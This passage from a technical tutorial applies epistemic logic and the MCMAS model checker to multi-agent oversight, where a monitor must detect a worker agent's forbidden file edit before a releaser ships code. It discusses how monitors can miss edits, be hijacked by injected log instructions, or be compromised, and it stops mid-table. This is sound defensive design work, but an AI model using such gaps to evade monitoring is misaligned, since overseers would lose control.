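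G(A → P e) ∧ G(e → F^≤4 A) ∧ G(K_m P e → A).

The alarm is on only if there has been an edit. It comes on within four steps of any edit, and it is on whenever the monitor knows of an edit. The releaser waits while the report is "unknown". Once the worker has lost write access, this wait lasts at most four steps.

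## Stating what agents must know to act together

A monitor can raise an alarm based only on its own knowledge, but some tasks succeed only if several agents act together. Suppose the releaser is shipping code that needs a new database layout, and a database agent has to change the layout at the same moment. If only one of them acts, the service breaks. So each agent has to know what the other will do, which depends on what the other knows. How much nested knowledge this takes depends mainly on how close together in time the actions must be and how reliably messages arrive.

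### The coordinated attack

In the standard example, two generals, A and B, have divisions camped on opposite sides of a valley held by the enemy. They win if they attack at the same moment, but a division that attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. They initially have no plan, so if no messenger ever arrives, neither attacks. Halpern and Moses, who credit the problem to the computer scientist Jim Gray, show that any protocol that prevents a general from attacking alone also prevents both from ever attacking, even if every messenger gets through.

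To prove it, suppose that some protocol rules out lone attacks and that both generals attack in some run. Say that A sent B the last message that arrived before the attack.

1. Change the run so that this message gets lost, along with anything that B sends afterwards.
2. A receives the same messages in both runs, so A still attacks.
3. The protocol rules out lone attacks, so B attacks too.

Both generals attack in the new run, although fewer messages arrived. Repeating the steps eventually gives a run in which both attack without any message having arrived. This contradicts the assumption that they had no plan, so the original run is impossible.

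The proof applies to both the releaser and the database agent. It assumes that each agent's behavior depends only on what it has observed. It also covers agents that make random choices, because we can hold each agent's random draws fixed.

Agents can still act together on a plan they had from the start. If both are configured to switch at noon and their clocks are synchronized, they don't need to exchange messages. But the plan can't depend on anything that one agent learns later and has to report over an unreliable link.

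The plan also has to be explicit. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that even two copies of the same language model don't already share conventions. Pairs of agents had to coordinate without prior agreement, for example on whether a light that is on stands for a cat or a dog. Telling both agents that they were the same model made their coordination worse. Some agents tried to derive a code by putting the options in order, but they often chose different orders.

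### What each acknowledgement adds

The generals might try to solve the problem with acknowledgements. Let p be "A has proposed a switch".

| Message that arrives | What becomes true |
|---|---|
| A's proposal | K_B p |
| B's acknowledgement | K_A K_B p |
| A's acknowledgement of that | K_B K_A K_B p |
| B's acknowledgement of that | K_A K_B K_A K_B p |

Each delivered message adds one level of nested knowledge, and the sender of the latest message doesn't know whether it arrived. After any finite number of deliveries, the agents have only finitely many levels of this knowledge.

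A fixed number of levels is enough for some tasks. In the muddy children puzzle with k muddy children, "everyone knows that everyone knows ... that someone is muddy" must hold, with "everyone knows" appearing k times, before the muddy children can work out their own state. Halpern and Moses prove that no finite number of levels is enough for a perfectly simultaneous switch.

Let ψ be "both agents are switching now", and suppose that a protocol never lets one agent switch without the other. Then ψ is true whenever either agent switches, so by the knowledge of preconditions principle, each agent knows ψ whenever it switches. So if both agents switch at some point, ψ is also true at every point that either agent can't distinguish from it. Both agents switch at those points too, so the same argument applies there, and ψ remains true however many such steps we take. This is the condition for common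 knowledge, so whenever the agents switch, they have common knowledge that they are switching.

### When messages can create common knowledge

Common knowledge must also arise for all agents in a group at once. If a fact is common knowledge, every agent in the group knows that it is common knowledge. An agent whose local state hasn't changed knows exactly what it knew a moment before. So when a fact becomes common knowledge, every agent's local state must change at that moment.

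Agents can't gain common knowledge by sending messages over unreliable links. Halpern and Moses compare any run with one that has the same initial states and clock readings but in which no message has arrived, and prove that the same facts are common knowledge at the same time in both. The proof again removes delivered messages one at a time. It also works if every message eventually arrives but can take any length of time, because at any given time a message might still be on its way. So A's messages can't make it common knowledge that A has proposed a switch. The agents can still have common knowledge that it is five o'clock if they share a clock.

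Even a strict limit on delivery time isn't always enough for common knowledge. Suppose a message from A to B arrives either at once or after one second, and the agents have no shared clock. A has to wait one second before it knows that B has the message. B doesn't know when A sent it, so B has to wait one second after receiving it before it knows that A knows this. A doesn't know when B's wait began, so A can't be sure that the wait is over until two seconds after sending. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents would never reach it.

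The problem is uncertainty about the delay. If every message took exactly one second, the agents would have common knowledge of the message one second after A sent it. A shared clock also solves the problem if A writes the sending time into the message.

Real systems always have some uncertainty about timing. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) concludes that new common knowledge therefore never arises in reality if we measure time finely enough, for instance in milliseconds. Yet people and computers do reach agreements, an apparent paradox that *Common knowledge revisited* discusses. Part of the answer is that most tasks don't require perfect simultaneity.

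Halpern and Moses also describe when agents can safely act as if they had common knowledge. Suppose an orchestrator, a program that runs the agents in rounds, delivers all of a round's messages before any agent starts the next round. The agents don't start at the same instant, but they can't observe the difference, so a designer can treat the rounds as simultaneous. This is no longer safe if someone outside the rounds can notice the gap, such as a customer whose request arrives after the code has changed but before the database has.

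### Weaker forms of common knowledge

Common knowledge satisfies a useful equation. If X stands for "φ is common knowledge", then X is true exactly when everyone knows both φ and X. Halpern and Moses get weaker notions by changing "everyone knows" in this equation:

- With ε-common knowledge, all the agents come to know φ and X within a time window of length ε. This is the condition for actions that must happen within ε of each other.
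- With eventual common knowledge, each agent knows φ and X at some time in the run. This is the condition for a decision that every agent must adopt if any of them does, with no deadline.
- With timestamped common knowledge, each agent knows φ and X when its own clock shows a given time T. This suits protocols that proceed in numbered rounds or fix a time for an action.

A timestamp is often the simplest way to schedule a joint switch. Suppose every message arrives within five seconds, and the agents' clocks differ by at most one second. At 12:00:00 on its own clock, A sends "switch at 12:00:06". The message reaches B by the time B's clock shows 12:00:06, so the agents switch within one second of each other. If the clocks were identical, the planned switch would be ordinary common knowledge by 12:00:06.

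What messages can achieve depends on the links and clocks:

| Links and clocks | Common knowledge | ε-common knowledge | Eventual common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages may get lost | No | No | No |
| All messages arrive, with no limit on the delay | No | No | Yes |
| All messages arrive within a known range of times, but there is no exact shared clock | No | Yes, if ε covers the range | Yes |
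| All messages arrive within a known time, and there is an exact shared clock | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row means that when links may lose messages, the generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will too. The proof assumes, as before, that they don't attack if no messages arrive.

Stopping is different from starting because agents can treat a missing message as the signal to stop. Suppose two agents have synchronized clocks, and a message arrives one step after it was sent or not at all. Each agent sends "OK" at every step for as long as it has received every "OK" due so far. If a message is lost, its recipient notices at the next step and stops sending, and the other agent notices one step later. Halpern and Moses use this example to show that a failure of communication can itself become ε-common knowledge, with ε equal to one step. If the agents also stop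 work at the first missing "OK", they always stop within one step of each other. A joint shutdown can therefore work over links that cannot guarantee a joint start, although some shutdowns will be unnecessary.

### Acting on high probability

Many systems can accept a small risk that one agent acts alone. For these systems, the condition replaces "knows" with "p-believes", which means "gives probability at least p". An event is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on.

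*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check. An event F is p-evident if everyone p-believes F whenever F is true. E is common p-belief in a situation if some p-evident event F is true there and everyone p-believes E whenever F is true.

Suppose a program broadcasts "switch now" to n agents, each of which receives the message independently with probability 0.99. An agent that receives the message is certain that the program sent it, and assigns probability 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ to the other n − 1 agents having received it too. So if all the agents receive the message, they have common p-belief, for p = 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, that the program sent it.

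How confident an agent must be before it switches depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent gains g if all the agents switch together, loses c if it switches without all the others, and neither gains nor loses if it waits. Let p be the probability it assigns to all the others having received the message. If every other recipient switches, the agent should switch when p·g is at least (1 − p)·c, that is, when p ≥ c/(g + c). For a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the threshold is 90 percent.

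| Agents | A recipient's probability that all received the message | Should a recipient switch? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | Yes |
| 5 | 96% | Yes |
| 10 | 91% | Yes |
| 12 | 89.5% | No |
| 100 | 37% | No |

With ten agents the switch is worthwhile on average, but almost one broadcast in ten still fails to reach every agent. If the program always sends three copies and losses are independent, an agent misses all three only one time in a million. A recipient among ten is then more than 99.999 percent sure that everyone has the message. In practice, a network outage may block all three copies, so it is better to spread them over time or over different channels.

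### The email game

Acknowledgements can help less than extra copies of a message, and can even do harm. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that agents with many levels of nested knowledge can still be in a very different position from agents with common knowledge.

Suppose the switch is the right thing to do with probability 0.99, and only agent A finds out whether it is. If it is, A's computer sends B a message. Each computer automatically acknowledges every message it receives. Each message gets lost with probability 0.01, and the exchange ends at the first loss. These probabilities come from an example with the same structure in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999).

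| State | What happened | Messages A sent | Messages B sent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The switch is wrong, so A sends nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.00% |
| 1 | A's first message got lost | 1 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 2 | B's first message got lost | 1 | 1 | 0.98% |
| 3 | A's second message got lost | 2 | 1 | 0.97% |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |

Each agent knows only how many messages its own computer sent. If A's computer sent one message, A can't tell state 1 from state 2, and state 1 is slightly more likely, at 50.25 percent. If B's computer sent no messages, B can't tell state 0 from state 1, and state 0 is slightly more likely.

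Suppose each agent gains 1 from a correct joint switch, loses 2 by switching alone or wrongly, and gets 0 by waiting. In state 0, A knows that the switch is wrong and waits. If B has sent nothing, the state is more likely than not 0, so B waits too. If A has sent one message, the state is more likely than not 1, where B waits, so A waits. If B has sent one message, the state is more likely than not 2, where A waits, so B waits. The same argument applies to every later state in the table, so two agents who reason this way do not switch even after a hundred messages have arrived.

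If the agents exchanged no messages and A didn't look, both would be 99 percent sure that the switch was right, and they could profitably switch. As Morris points out, more information can reduce the degree of common p-belief. In the email game, an agent that gets no reply can't tell whether its own last message or the reply was lost, and the two are almost equally likely. If the protocol instead has A send one message and B never reply, A expects silence and can be 99 percent sure that the message arrived. Common 0.99-belief is then possible again, so a protocol should fix the number of acknowledgements in advance.

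The argument assumes that each agent reasons this way about the other. Two agents with a fixed rule such as "switch after three messages" would usually succeed, but one would sometimes switch alone. An agent that weighed the payoffs would also have reason to depart from the rule. Language-model agents may or may not reason this far, so there is good reason not to leave the decision to them.

For a joint switch, designers should check for common p-belief. Morris distinguishes it from a weaker condition, in which A p-believes E, A p-believes that B p-believes E, and so on along each chain. The two differ because an agent can give high probability to each of two statements but a lower probability to both being true. For any p below 1 and any r between one half and p, Morris constructs a case in which all the chains hold almost always but E is never even common r-belief.

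### Agents that exchange probabilities

Agents often have to agree on an estimate before they act. Under Aumann's agreement theorem, if two agents have a common prior (the same starting probabilities) and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

The proof uses the merged group of worlds from the background section, here called M. M is made up entirely of the first agent's groups. The first agent's probability for the event is common knowledge, so it has the same value, q₁, in each of these groups. The probability of the event given M is an average of these values, so it is also q₁. By the same argument with the second agent's groups, the probability given M is q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

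Two agents can disagree about a probability even when each knows the other's. In an example based on one by Aumann, there are four equally likely worlds, and a worker has misused a password in worlds 1 and 4. The file monitor can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and the network monitor can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}. In world 1, the file monitor gives misuse a probability of 1/2 and the network monitor gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability.

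Now let them announce their numbers in turn:

1. The file monitor announces 1/2. It would announce this in every world, so nobody learns anything.
2. The network monitor announces 1/3. In world 4 it would have announced 1, so this rules out world 4.
3. The file monitor announces 1/2 again. In world 3 it would now have announced 0, so this rules out world 3.
4. The network monitor is left with worlds 1 and 2, and announces 1/2.

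Such exchanges can be short even when there are very many worlds. According to *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Scott Aaronson proved that for two agents with a common prior to agree within a margin m, except with probability q, the number of messages need only grow in proportion to 1/(q·m²), regardless of the number of worlds.

If agents that share a prior still disagree after a lasting public exchange, some assumption has failed, so a designer could treat the disagreement as a warning sign. Agreement is much less informative, because agents that exchange only verdicts can miss what they would learn by exchanging evidence. Suppose one monitor sees one fair coin, another sees a second, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each assigns this a probability of 1/2 whatever it sees, so they agree from the start, although they could settle the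 question by pooling their observations.

Without a common prior, agents can disagree forever. Suppose two monitors see the same log entry, which is ten times as likely after a violation as without one. The first monitor's probability of a violation rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent, and the second's rises from 20 percent to about 71 percent. Announcing these probabilities to each other, however often, won't bring them closer. Both monitors agree on the factor of ten, so it is more useful for them to report the strength of the evidence and let the releaser apply a single prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* drops the common prior assumption because an AI system can't be expected to start with the same prior as every person it works with on every task.

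A common prior alone isn't enough either. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists assumptions that Aumann uses in his proof but leaves out of his statement of the theorem. For example, it must be common knowledge among the agents which prior they share and that each updates it by the standard rule of conditional probability.

### Faulty and lying agents

So far the agents have been honest. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may do anything, including sending different lies to different agents. A designer usually can't say which agents are Byzantine, but may be able to assume that at most f are.

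Fimml (2017), in *Temporal-Epistemic Logic in Byzantine Message-Passing Contexts*, proved that a correct agent must have received messages from at least f + 1 other agents to know a fact that would be false if all the other agents had done and seen nothing so far. If it had heard from f or fewer, they might all be faulty and have invented their messages when nothing had happened. The agent would have received the same messages in that run, so it can't know the fact.

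With at most one faulty agent, the releaser therefore needs reports from two monitors before it can know that a review took place. More messages from the same monitor don't help. Two reports are enough if they make the same claim, because at least one comes from a correct monitor, and correct monitors report only what they know. The maximum number of faulty agents, f, must include faults with a shared cause. If one malicious instruction in a log can take over three monitors that read it, f is at least three, and the releaser needs at least four sources.

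A stronger protocol makes sure that all correct agents act if any of them does. Fimml describes one, based on earlier algorithms for synchronizing clocks, which needs at least 3f + 1 agents and reliable links. Applied to an emergency stop, it has these rules:

- If you see a reason to stop, send an alert to everyone.
- If you receive alerts from f + 1 agents, send one too.
- If you receive alerts from 2f + 1 agents, stop.

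An agent that stops has received alerts from at least f + 1 correct agents. These alerts eventually reach everyone, so every correct agent sends an alert and eventually stops. Faulty agents can't start this process alone, because f alerts are too few to trigger the second rule. With four agents and at most one faulty, the two thresholds are two and three alerts.

The agent's own observations may also be faulty. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) compares such an agent to a brain in a vat, whose perceptions carry no reliable information about the world. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) proves that an agent that can't rule this out can't know that any event occurred, even in runs where every agent is correct. So a releaser whose tools an attacker might have replaced can never satisfy K_d clean,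 and it could never ship under the original rule.

The usual remedy is to make the condition depend on the agent's own correctness. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) sets out two definitions, in which *correct_i* means that agent i is not faulty:

- Belief: B_i φ means K_i(correct_i → φ). The agent knows that φ is true if its own observations are sound.
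- Hope: H_i φ means correct_i → B_i φ. If agent i is correct, it believes φ.

Hope describes what a recipient learns from a message. When the monitor reports φ, the releaser can conclude only that the monitor is faulty or believes φ. *Communication Modalities* (2024) shows that if H_i φ holds for each of f + 1 agents, then φ is true. At least one of them is correct, so it believes φ, and what a correct agent believes in this sense is true. The releaser's rule becomes "ship only if K_d(correct_d → clean)". This rule protects against faulty monitors, but a compromised releaser may still ship anything, so another component must prevent that.

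Sometimes an agent can discover that it is faulty. In one of Fimml's examples, at most one agent is faulty, and an agent sends the number 1 to three others, which should send it back. If the replies are 1, 2 and 3, two agents have replied wrongly. They can't both be faulty, so the sender must be. If the replies are 1, 1 and 3, either the sender or the third agent is faulty, and the sender can't tell which. Three correct replies don't rule out a fault, since a faulty agent may behave correctly for any length of time.

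### Choosing a condition

A designer should look for the weakest knowledge condition that prevents the relevant failure, because stronger conditions require better communication links and more messages. A handover or a veto usually requires only one or two levels of nested knowledge, because one agent acts after another.

If agents can veto a release but their objections may get lost, the releaser can't take silence as consent. It needs explicit approval from every agent with a veto, and those approvals must remain valid until the release. If a single objection is enough to block a release, one faulty agent can block every release, but a releaser that ignores up to f objections to prevent this may ignore a genuine one.

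In the table, g is the gain from a joint switch and c is the loss from switching alone. If up to f agents may be faulty, each report has to come from f + 1 independent agents.

| Task | Weakest sufficient condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Handover: B starts only after A has stopped for good | K_B(A has stopped) | One message from A |
| Handover in which A then deletes its own copy of the work | Before deleting, K_A K_B(B has the work) | One message and one acknowledgement |
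| Joint switch at exactly the same moment | Common knowledge | A plan from the start with a shared clock, or timely messages with a shared clock |
| Joint switch within a fixed window | ε-common knowledge, for example through a timestamp | A limit on message delays, and clocks that nearly agree if the switch uses a timestamp |
| Joint switch with no deadline | Eventual common knowledge | Messages that always arrive in the end |
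| Joint switch that may occasionally fail | Common p-belief with p ≥ c/(g + c) | Few recipients or repeated copies, and a fixed number of acknowledgements |
| Joint stop over unreliable links | ε-common knowledge that a message is missing | Regular "OK" messages, synchronized clocks, and a rule to stop when one is missing |
| Veto: the releaser acts unless another agent objects | K_d(nobody objects) | Approval from every agent with a veto, or a deadline by which any objection is certain to arrive |

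## Checking a knowledge condition with a model checker

The examples so far were small enough to check by hand, but three agents with ten yes-or-no variables each have more than a billion combined states. A model checker takes a description of the agents and a formula expressing the protocol's knowledge condition, and decides whether the formula holds. If it doesn't, the checker can often produce a run in which it fails.

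MCMAS is a good tool to start with because its input language, ISPL, follows the interpreted systems of Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi. According to the tool's manual, Imperial College London's *MCMAS v1.2.2*, each agent has variables, a list of actions, a protocol that defines which actions the agent may take in each local state, and evolution rules that update its variables. All agents act at once at every step. An extra agent, the Environment, holds everything that doesn't belong to another agent.

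### Writing the protocol

Suppose the worker may edit the forbidden file as long as it has write access. The monitor opens the log, reads it and reports what it found. The releaser ships the code after a good report and holds it after a bad one. Before writing this in ISPL, it helps to list the variables and who observes them:

| Variable | Belongs to | Who observes it |
|---|---|---|
| *edited*: has there been an edit? | Environment | Nobody directly, but the log shows it to a monitor that reads the log |
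| *access*: can the worker write to the file? | Worker | Worker |
| *state*: idle, reading, ok or alert | Monitor | Monitor |
| *state*: waiting, cleared, held or shipped | Releaser | Releaser |

The complete file is:

```
Agent Environment
  Vars:
    edited : boolean;
  end Vars
  Actions = {show_clean, show_edit};
  Protocol:
    edited=false : {show_clean};
    edited=true  : {show_edit};
  end Protocol
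  Evolution:
    edited=true if Worker.Action=edit;
  end Evolution
end Agent

Agent Worker
  Vars:
    access : boolean;
  end Vars
  Actions = {edit, leave};
  Protocol:
    access=true  : {edit, leave};
    access=false : {leave};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    access=false if Releaser.Action=ship;
  end Evolution
end Agent

Agent Monitor
  Vars:
    state : {idle, reading, ok, alert};
  end Vars
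  Actions = {open_log, read_log, say_clean, say_edit};
  Protocol:
    state=idle    : {open_log};
    state=reading : {read_log};
    state=ok      : {say_clean};
    state=alert   : {say_edit};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    state=reading if Action=open_log;
    state=ok if Action=read_log and Environment.Action=show_clean;
    state=alert if Action=read_log and Environment.Action=show_edit;
  end Evolution
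end Agent

Agent Releaser
  Vars:
    state : {waiting, cleared, held, shipped};
  end Vars
  Actions = {wait, ship};
  Protocol:
    state=cleared : {ship};
    Other : {wait};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    state=cleared if state=waiting and Monitor.Action=say_clean;
    state=held if state=waiting and Monitor.Action=say_edit;
    state=shipped if Action=ship;
  end Evolution
end Agent

Evaluation
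  clean    if Environment.edited=false;
  shipping if Releaser.state=cleared;
end Evaluation

InitStates
  Environment.edited=false and Worker.access=true and
  Monitor.state=idle and Releaser.state=waiting;
end InitStates

Formulae
  EF shipping;
  AG (shipping -> K(Releaser, clean));
end Formulae
```

MCMAS uses the temporal logic CTL, in which every temporal operator comes with an A ("in every continuation") or an E ("in some continuation"). The second formula is the requirement G(release → K_d clean). A releaser that never ships would satisfy it trivially, so the first formula tests whether the releaser can ever ship.

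Some choices in the file come from limits of the language. CTL has no operator for the past, so the file uses the variable *edited*, which stays true after an edit, in place of P e. The basic facts in a formula can refer to variables but not actions, so *shipping* stands for the state in which shipping is the releaser's only allowed action.

The treatment of knowledge is the easiest part to get wrong. MCMAS computes what an agent knows from the current values of its own variables and any Environment variables it can observe. Every agent's rules may refer to the other agents' actions, but an action affects what an agent later knows only if a rule stores it in a variable. The monitor therefore learns nothing from the log until it reads it, and the worker in this model doesn't know whether it has edited the file, since *access* is its only variable.

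### Reading the counterexample

The model is small enough to list its states by hand, and the verdicts below come from this list rather than from running the tool. Each entry gives the file, the monitor and the releaser. The right-hand column shows a repaired version, explained below. The table leaves out states that appeared in an earlier row.

| Steps taken | Access ends when the releaser ships | Access ends when the monitor opens the log |
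|---|---|---|
| 0 | clean, idle, waiting | clean, idle, waiting |
| 1 | clean, reading, waiting; edited, reading, waiting | clean, reading, waiting; edited, reading, waiting |
| 2 | clean, ok, waiting; edited, ok, waiting; edited, alert, waiting | clean, ok, waiting; edited, alert, waiting |
| 3 | clean, ok, cleared; edited, ok, cleared; edited, alert, held | clean, ok, cleared; edited, alert, held |
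| 4 | clean, ok, shipped; edited, ok, shipped | clean, ok, shipped |
| Total | 11 states | 8 states |

In the model file as written, the first formula is true and the second is false. After three steps, the releaser may be cleared to ship while the file is clean, but it is in the same local state when the worker has edited the file without the monitor detecting it. The releaser therefore never knows that the file is clean, even in runs where the worker makes no such edit.

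With the option `-c 1`, MCMAS prints a counterexample as text. The graphical interface draws steps in time as black arrows, labeled with every agent's action, and connects states that an agent cannot distinguish with red arrows, labeled with that agent's name. A counterexample here might consist of three black arrows, in which the worker leaves the file alone, and a red arrow labeled "Releaser" to the state *edited, ok, cleared*. Nothing goes wrong along the black arrows. The fault is in the state at the end of the red arrow, and the designer has to work out how the system could have got there. MCMAS has a simulator for stepping through the model, which can help. In our case, the system gets there when the worker edits the file while the monitor is reading the log or sending its report.

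### Repairing the protocol or the formula

To repair the protocol, we can take away the worker's access when the monitor opens the log. This changes one line in the Worker:

```
    access=false if Monitor.Action=open_log;
```

The releaser is now cleared in only one state, and the file is clean in that state, so both formulas are true. The monitor still needs separate steps for opening and reading. If it did both in one step, the worker could edit the file during that step. The log would then show a clean file, and the worker would lose access too late to prevent the edit.

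Sometimes the protocol has to stay as it is, for instance because the worker needs access for other tasks. The designer can then weaken the formula, so that the releaser only has to know that the file was clean when the monitor read the log. This takes another Environment variable, *passed*, which starts as false, and a rule to set it:

```
    passed=true if Monitor.Action=read_log and edited=false;
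```

If the basic fact *was_clean* stands for "*passed* is true", the formula AG (shipping -> K(Releaser, was_clean)) is true of the original protocol. However, MCMAS would report it as false unless the model file begins with the line `Semantics=SingleAssignment;`. By default, when two rules of one agent apply at the same step, the tool treats them as alternatives and carries out only one. If the worker edits the file just as the monitor reads the log, the Environment would either record the edit or set *passed*, but not both. Surprising verdicts often result from modelling errors of this kind, so the number of reachable states that MCMAS prints is worth comparing with a hand count on a small version.

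Any ordinary model checker can check the releaser's requirement. By Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle, AG (shipping -> clean) implies AG (shipping -> K(Releaser, clean)), so checking the first formula is enough. The knowledge operator is needed for requirements that are not tied to an action in this way, such as that a fact stays secret, that a monitor finds something out, or that an agent waits no longer than it needs to.

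### Adding faults to the model

Diagnosability is such a requirement. For the repaired protocol it reads

AG (!clean -> AF K(Monitor, !clean)),

where the exclamation mark means "not". The formula is true, because an edited file always leads the monitor to the state *alert*, and the monitor is in that state only if the file has been edited. For a deadline of two steps, AX AX replaces AF, and the formula is still true.

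All of this assumes that the log never misses an edit. To test what depends on the assumption, we can give the Environment a fault:

```
    edited=true  : {show_edit, show_clean};
```

The log may now show an edited file as clean, so the monitor can reach *ok* when the file has been edited. This makes both the diagnosability formula and the releaser's requirement false. Jonathan Ezekiel and Alessio Lomuscio automated this method for MCMAS in 2009 with a program that inserts faults into a correct model. The checker can then test whether the agents detect the faults or recover from them.

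If a fault can recur forever, that alone often makes an "eventually" formula false. In the manual's main example, a sender repeats a bit over an unreliable channel until it gets an acknowledgement. The formula "the sender will eventually know that the receiver knows the bit" is true only if the file includes a fairness condition, in this case that the channel works in both directions infinitely often. Without the condition, the model contains a run in which every message gets lost. A second formula, that the sender has this knowledge whenever it has received an acknowledgement, is true with or without the condition.

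### How a checker avoids listing the states

Most current tools store sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the variables, asked in a fixed order, that ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Where two branches would continue in the same way, the diagram merges them.

For example, the set of all states in which an even number of 100 flags are on has 2⁹⁹ members, about 6 × 10²⁹, which is too many for any computer to list. But after each question, the diagram only has to record whether the count so far is even or odd, so it needs one question node for the first flag and two for each of the others, or 199 in total.

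A checker can also compute knowledge on whole sets at a time. To find the states where K_i φ holds, MCMAS

1. takes the set of reachable states where φ is false;
2. adds every reachable state that agent i cannot distinguish from one of these;
3. returns all the other reachable states.

In the second step, the tool deletes from the diagram every variable that the agent can't observe, then keeps only the reachable states. In the repaired protocol, the file is edited in some states where the releaser is waiting and in one where it holds the code. Step 2 therefore adds every state in which the releaser is waiting or holding. K_d clean is true in the two states that remain, where the releaser is cleared or has shipped. In the original protocol, an edit is compatible with all four of the releaser's local states, so K_d clean is true in no reachable state.

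A BDD can become very large if its variables are in a bad order. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of n pairs of variables and the condition that both members of at least one pair are true. If all the first members come before any of the second, the diagram must distinguish every combination of the first members' values and needs at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ nodes. For 20 pairs, that is about two million. If the members of each pair are next to each other, about 40 nodes are enough. Tools therefore try to find a good order automatically, but a designer who can choose the order should keep related variables together.

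Behnke and colleagues compare BDDs with another compact representation, called mental programs. A mental program describes how to turn the actual world into any world that the agent considers possible. For a worker that sees whether there was an edit but not whether there was a review, the program is "set *reviewed* to true or to false". The more an agent observes, the shorter its mental program becomes, while the formula behind the BDD grows longer. They prove that for some short mental programs, every equivalent BDD is exponentially large, and conjecture that the reverse can happen too.

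The paper's results cover worst cases and include no running times. One of its algorithms goes through the possible worlds one by one, which takes little memory but can take exponential time. The BDD method works well in practice but may need exponential memory. The paper recommends writing a system directly in compact form, because a designer who first lists all the worlds has already done the work that the compact form was meant to avoid.

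### Choosing a tool

The main tools differ in what they let an agent remember and in which formulas they accept.

| Tool | Formulas | What agents remember | State of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | CTL; individual, distributed and common knowledge; what a group can bring about | What the designer stores in variables | Version 1.3.0 is the latest public release |
| MCK | CTL and linear-time formulas; individual and common knowledge; some probabilities | One of four options, chosen for each formula | Researchers were using and extending it in 2025 |
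| SMCDEL | Knowledge before and after announcements and other events | Everything, as in any DEL update | Version 1.3.0 dates from April 2024 |

The release information for MCMAS comes from Imperial College London, and the information for SMCDEL comes from *smcdel* (2024), its entry on Hackage, the Haskell package archive. All three tools are research software, and a team that depends on one should be prepared to fix problems itself.

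MCK, from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), is the natural choice when it is unclear how much the agents remember. According to UNSW's *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014), the user can base an agent's knowledge on its current observation, on its current observation and the clock, or on all its observations, with or without a clock. The designer can therefore check the same protocol with different kinds of memory by changing a keyword in front of the formula. The tool's home page, UNSW's *Model Checking Knowledge*, links to a version that runs in a web browser.

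The stronger kinds of memory limit which formulas an algorithm accepts. With perfect recall and a clock, MCK's BDD algorithm for "always" accepts G(release → K_d clean), which involves one agent's knowledge, but not G(release → K_d K_m clean). For the nested formula, the user can use bounded model checking, which looks for counterexamples up to a chosen number of steps. If it finds none, a longer counterexample may still exist.

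MCMAS has no such switch, although researchers have built an extension for agents that remember a limited number of past observations. It adds formulas about strategy, which can state, for example, that the worker and a compromised monitor together have a way to get an edited file shipped, whatever the releaser does. When such a formula is true, the tool can often produce the strategy. By default, however, an agent may act differently in two situations that it cannot tell apart, so a strategy may depend on the agent guessing correctly. The option `-uniform` rules this out.

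SMCDEL fits the short exchanges for which DEL is the better logic. Its input lists the variables, a law that determines which combinations of their values are possible, and the variables that each agent observes. In the four-world model of the worker, the monitor and the releaser, the monitor observes the edit only if it has reviewed the log. To represent this, we can add a variable for "the review shows an edit", with a law that makes it true exactly when there was both an edit and a review. The monitor then observes this variable and whether it did the review.

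*SMCDEL*, Gattinger's documentation for the program of the same name, gives an example file for three muddy children. One query is for the states in which Alice knows whether she is muddy after the father announces that at least one child is. The program returns two states, one in which only Alice is muddy and one in which nobody is. It includes the second because [!φ]ψ (ψ holds after φ is announced) is true by definition wherever φ is false, and the father's announcement would be false in that state. To exclude such states, the designer has to add the requirement that the announcement is true. The ready-made program handles only public announcements, so a designer who wants private messages or secret copies has to use SMCDEL as a Haskell library.

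SMCDEL's predecessor is DEMO, a program by Jan van Eijck that lists every world. *Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2015), which introduced SMCDEL, reports that the program solved well-known benchmark puzzles much faster than earlier DEL methods. For protocols with random events, the probabilistic model checker EPMC has an extension that combines knowledge with the probabilities of what happens next.

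### The dining cryptographers

A standard test for these tools is a protocol for anonymous messages. Three cryptographers have had dinner, and either one of them or their employer, the US National Security Agency (NSA), has paid. They want to find out whether the NSA paid, without exposing a colleague who did.

Each pair of neighbors tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then says whether the two coins they can see show the same side or different sides, and a cryptographer who paid says the opposite of the truth. Each coin counts in two of the statements, so the number who say "different" is even if nobody lies and odd if one cryptographer does.

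Anonymity means that the others don't know who paid. Suppose the second cryptographer paid. The first can't see the coin between the second and the third. If that coin had shown its other side and the third had paid instead, all three would have said the same things. The first cryptographer therefore considers it possible that either colleague paid.

The formula for the model checker expresses the condition that if the first cryptographer didn't pay, after the statements it knows either that nobody at the table paid, or that one of the others did but not which one. A designer could use the same pattern to check whether several reviewing agents can veto a release anonymously.

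Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2017), in *MCMAS*, used three tools to check this formula for increasing numbers of cryptographers. The third tool, MCTK, adds support for knowledge to an ordinary model checker. They ran the tools on a 2.3 GHz processor with 8 GB of memory and stopped any run that reached 24 hours. In all three tools, an agent's knowledge depended only on its current local state.

| Cryptographers | MCMAS | MCK | MCTK |
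|---|---|---|---|
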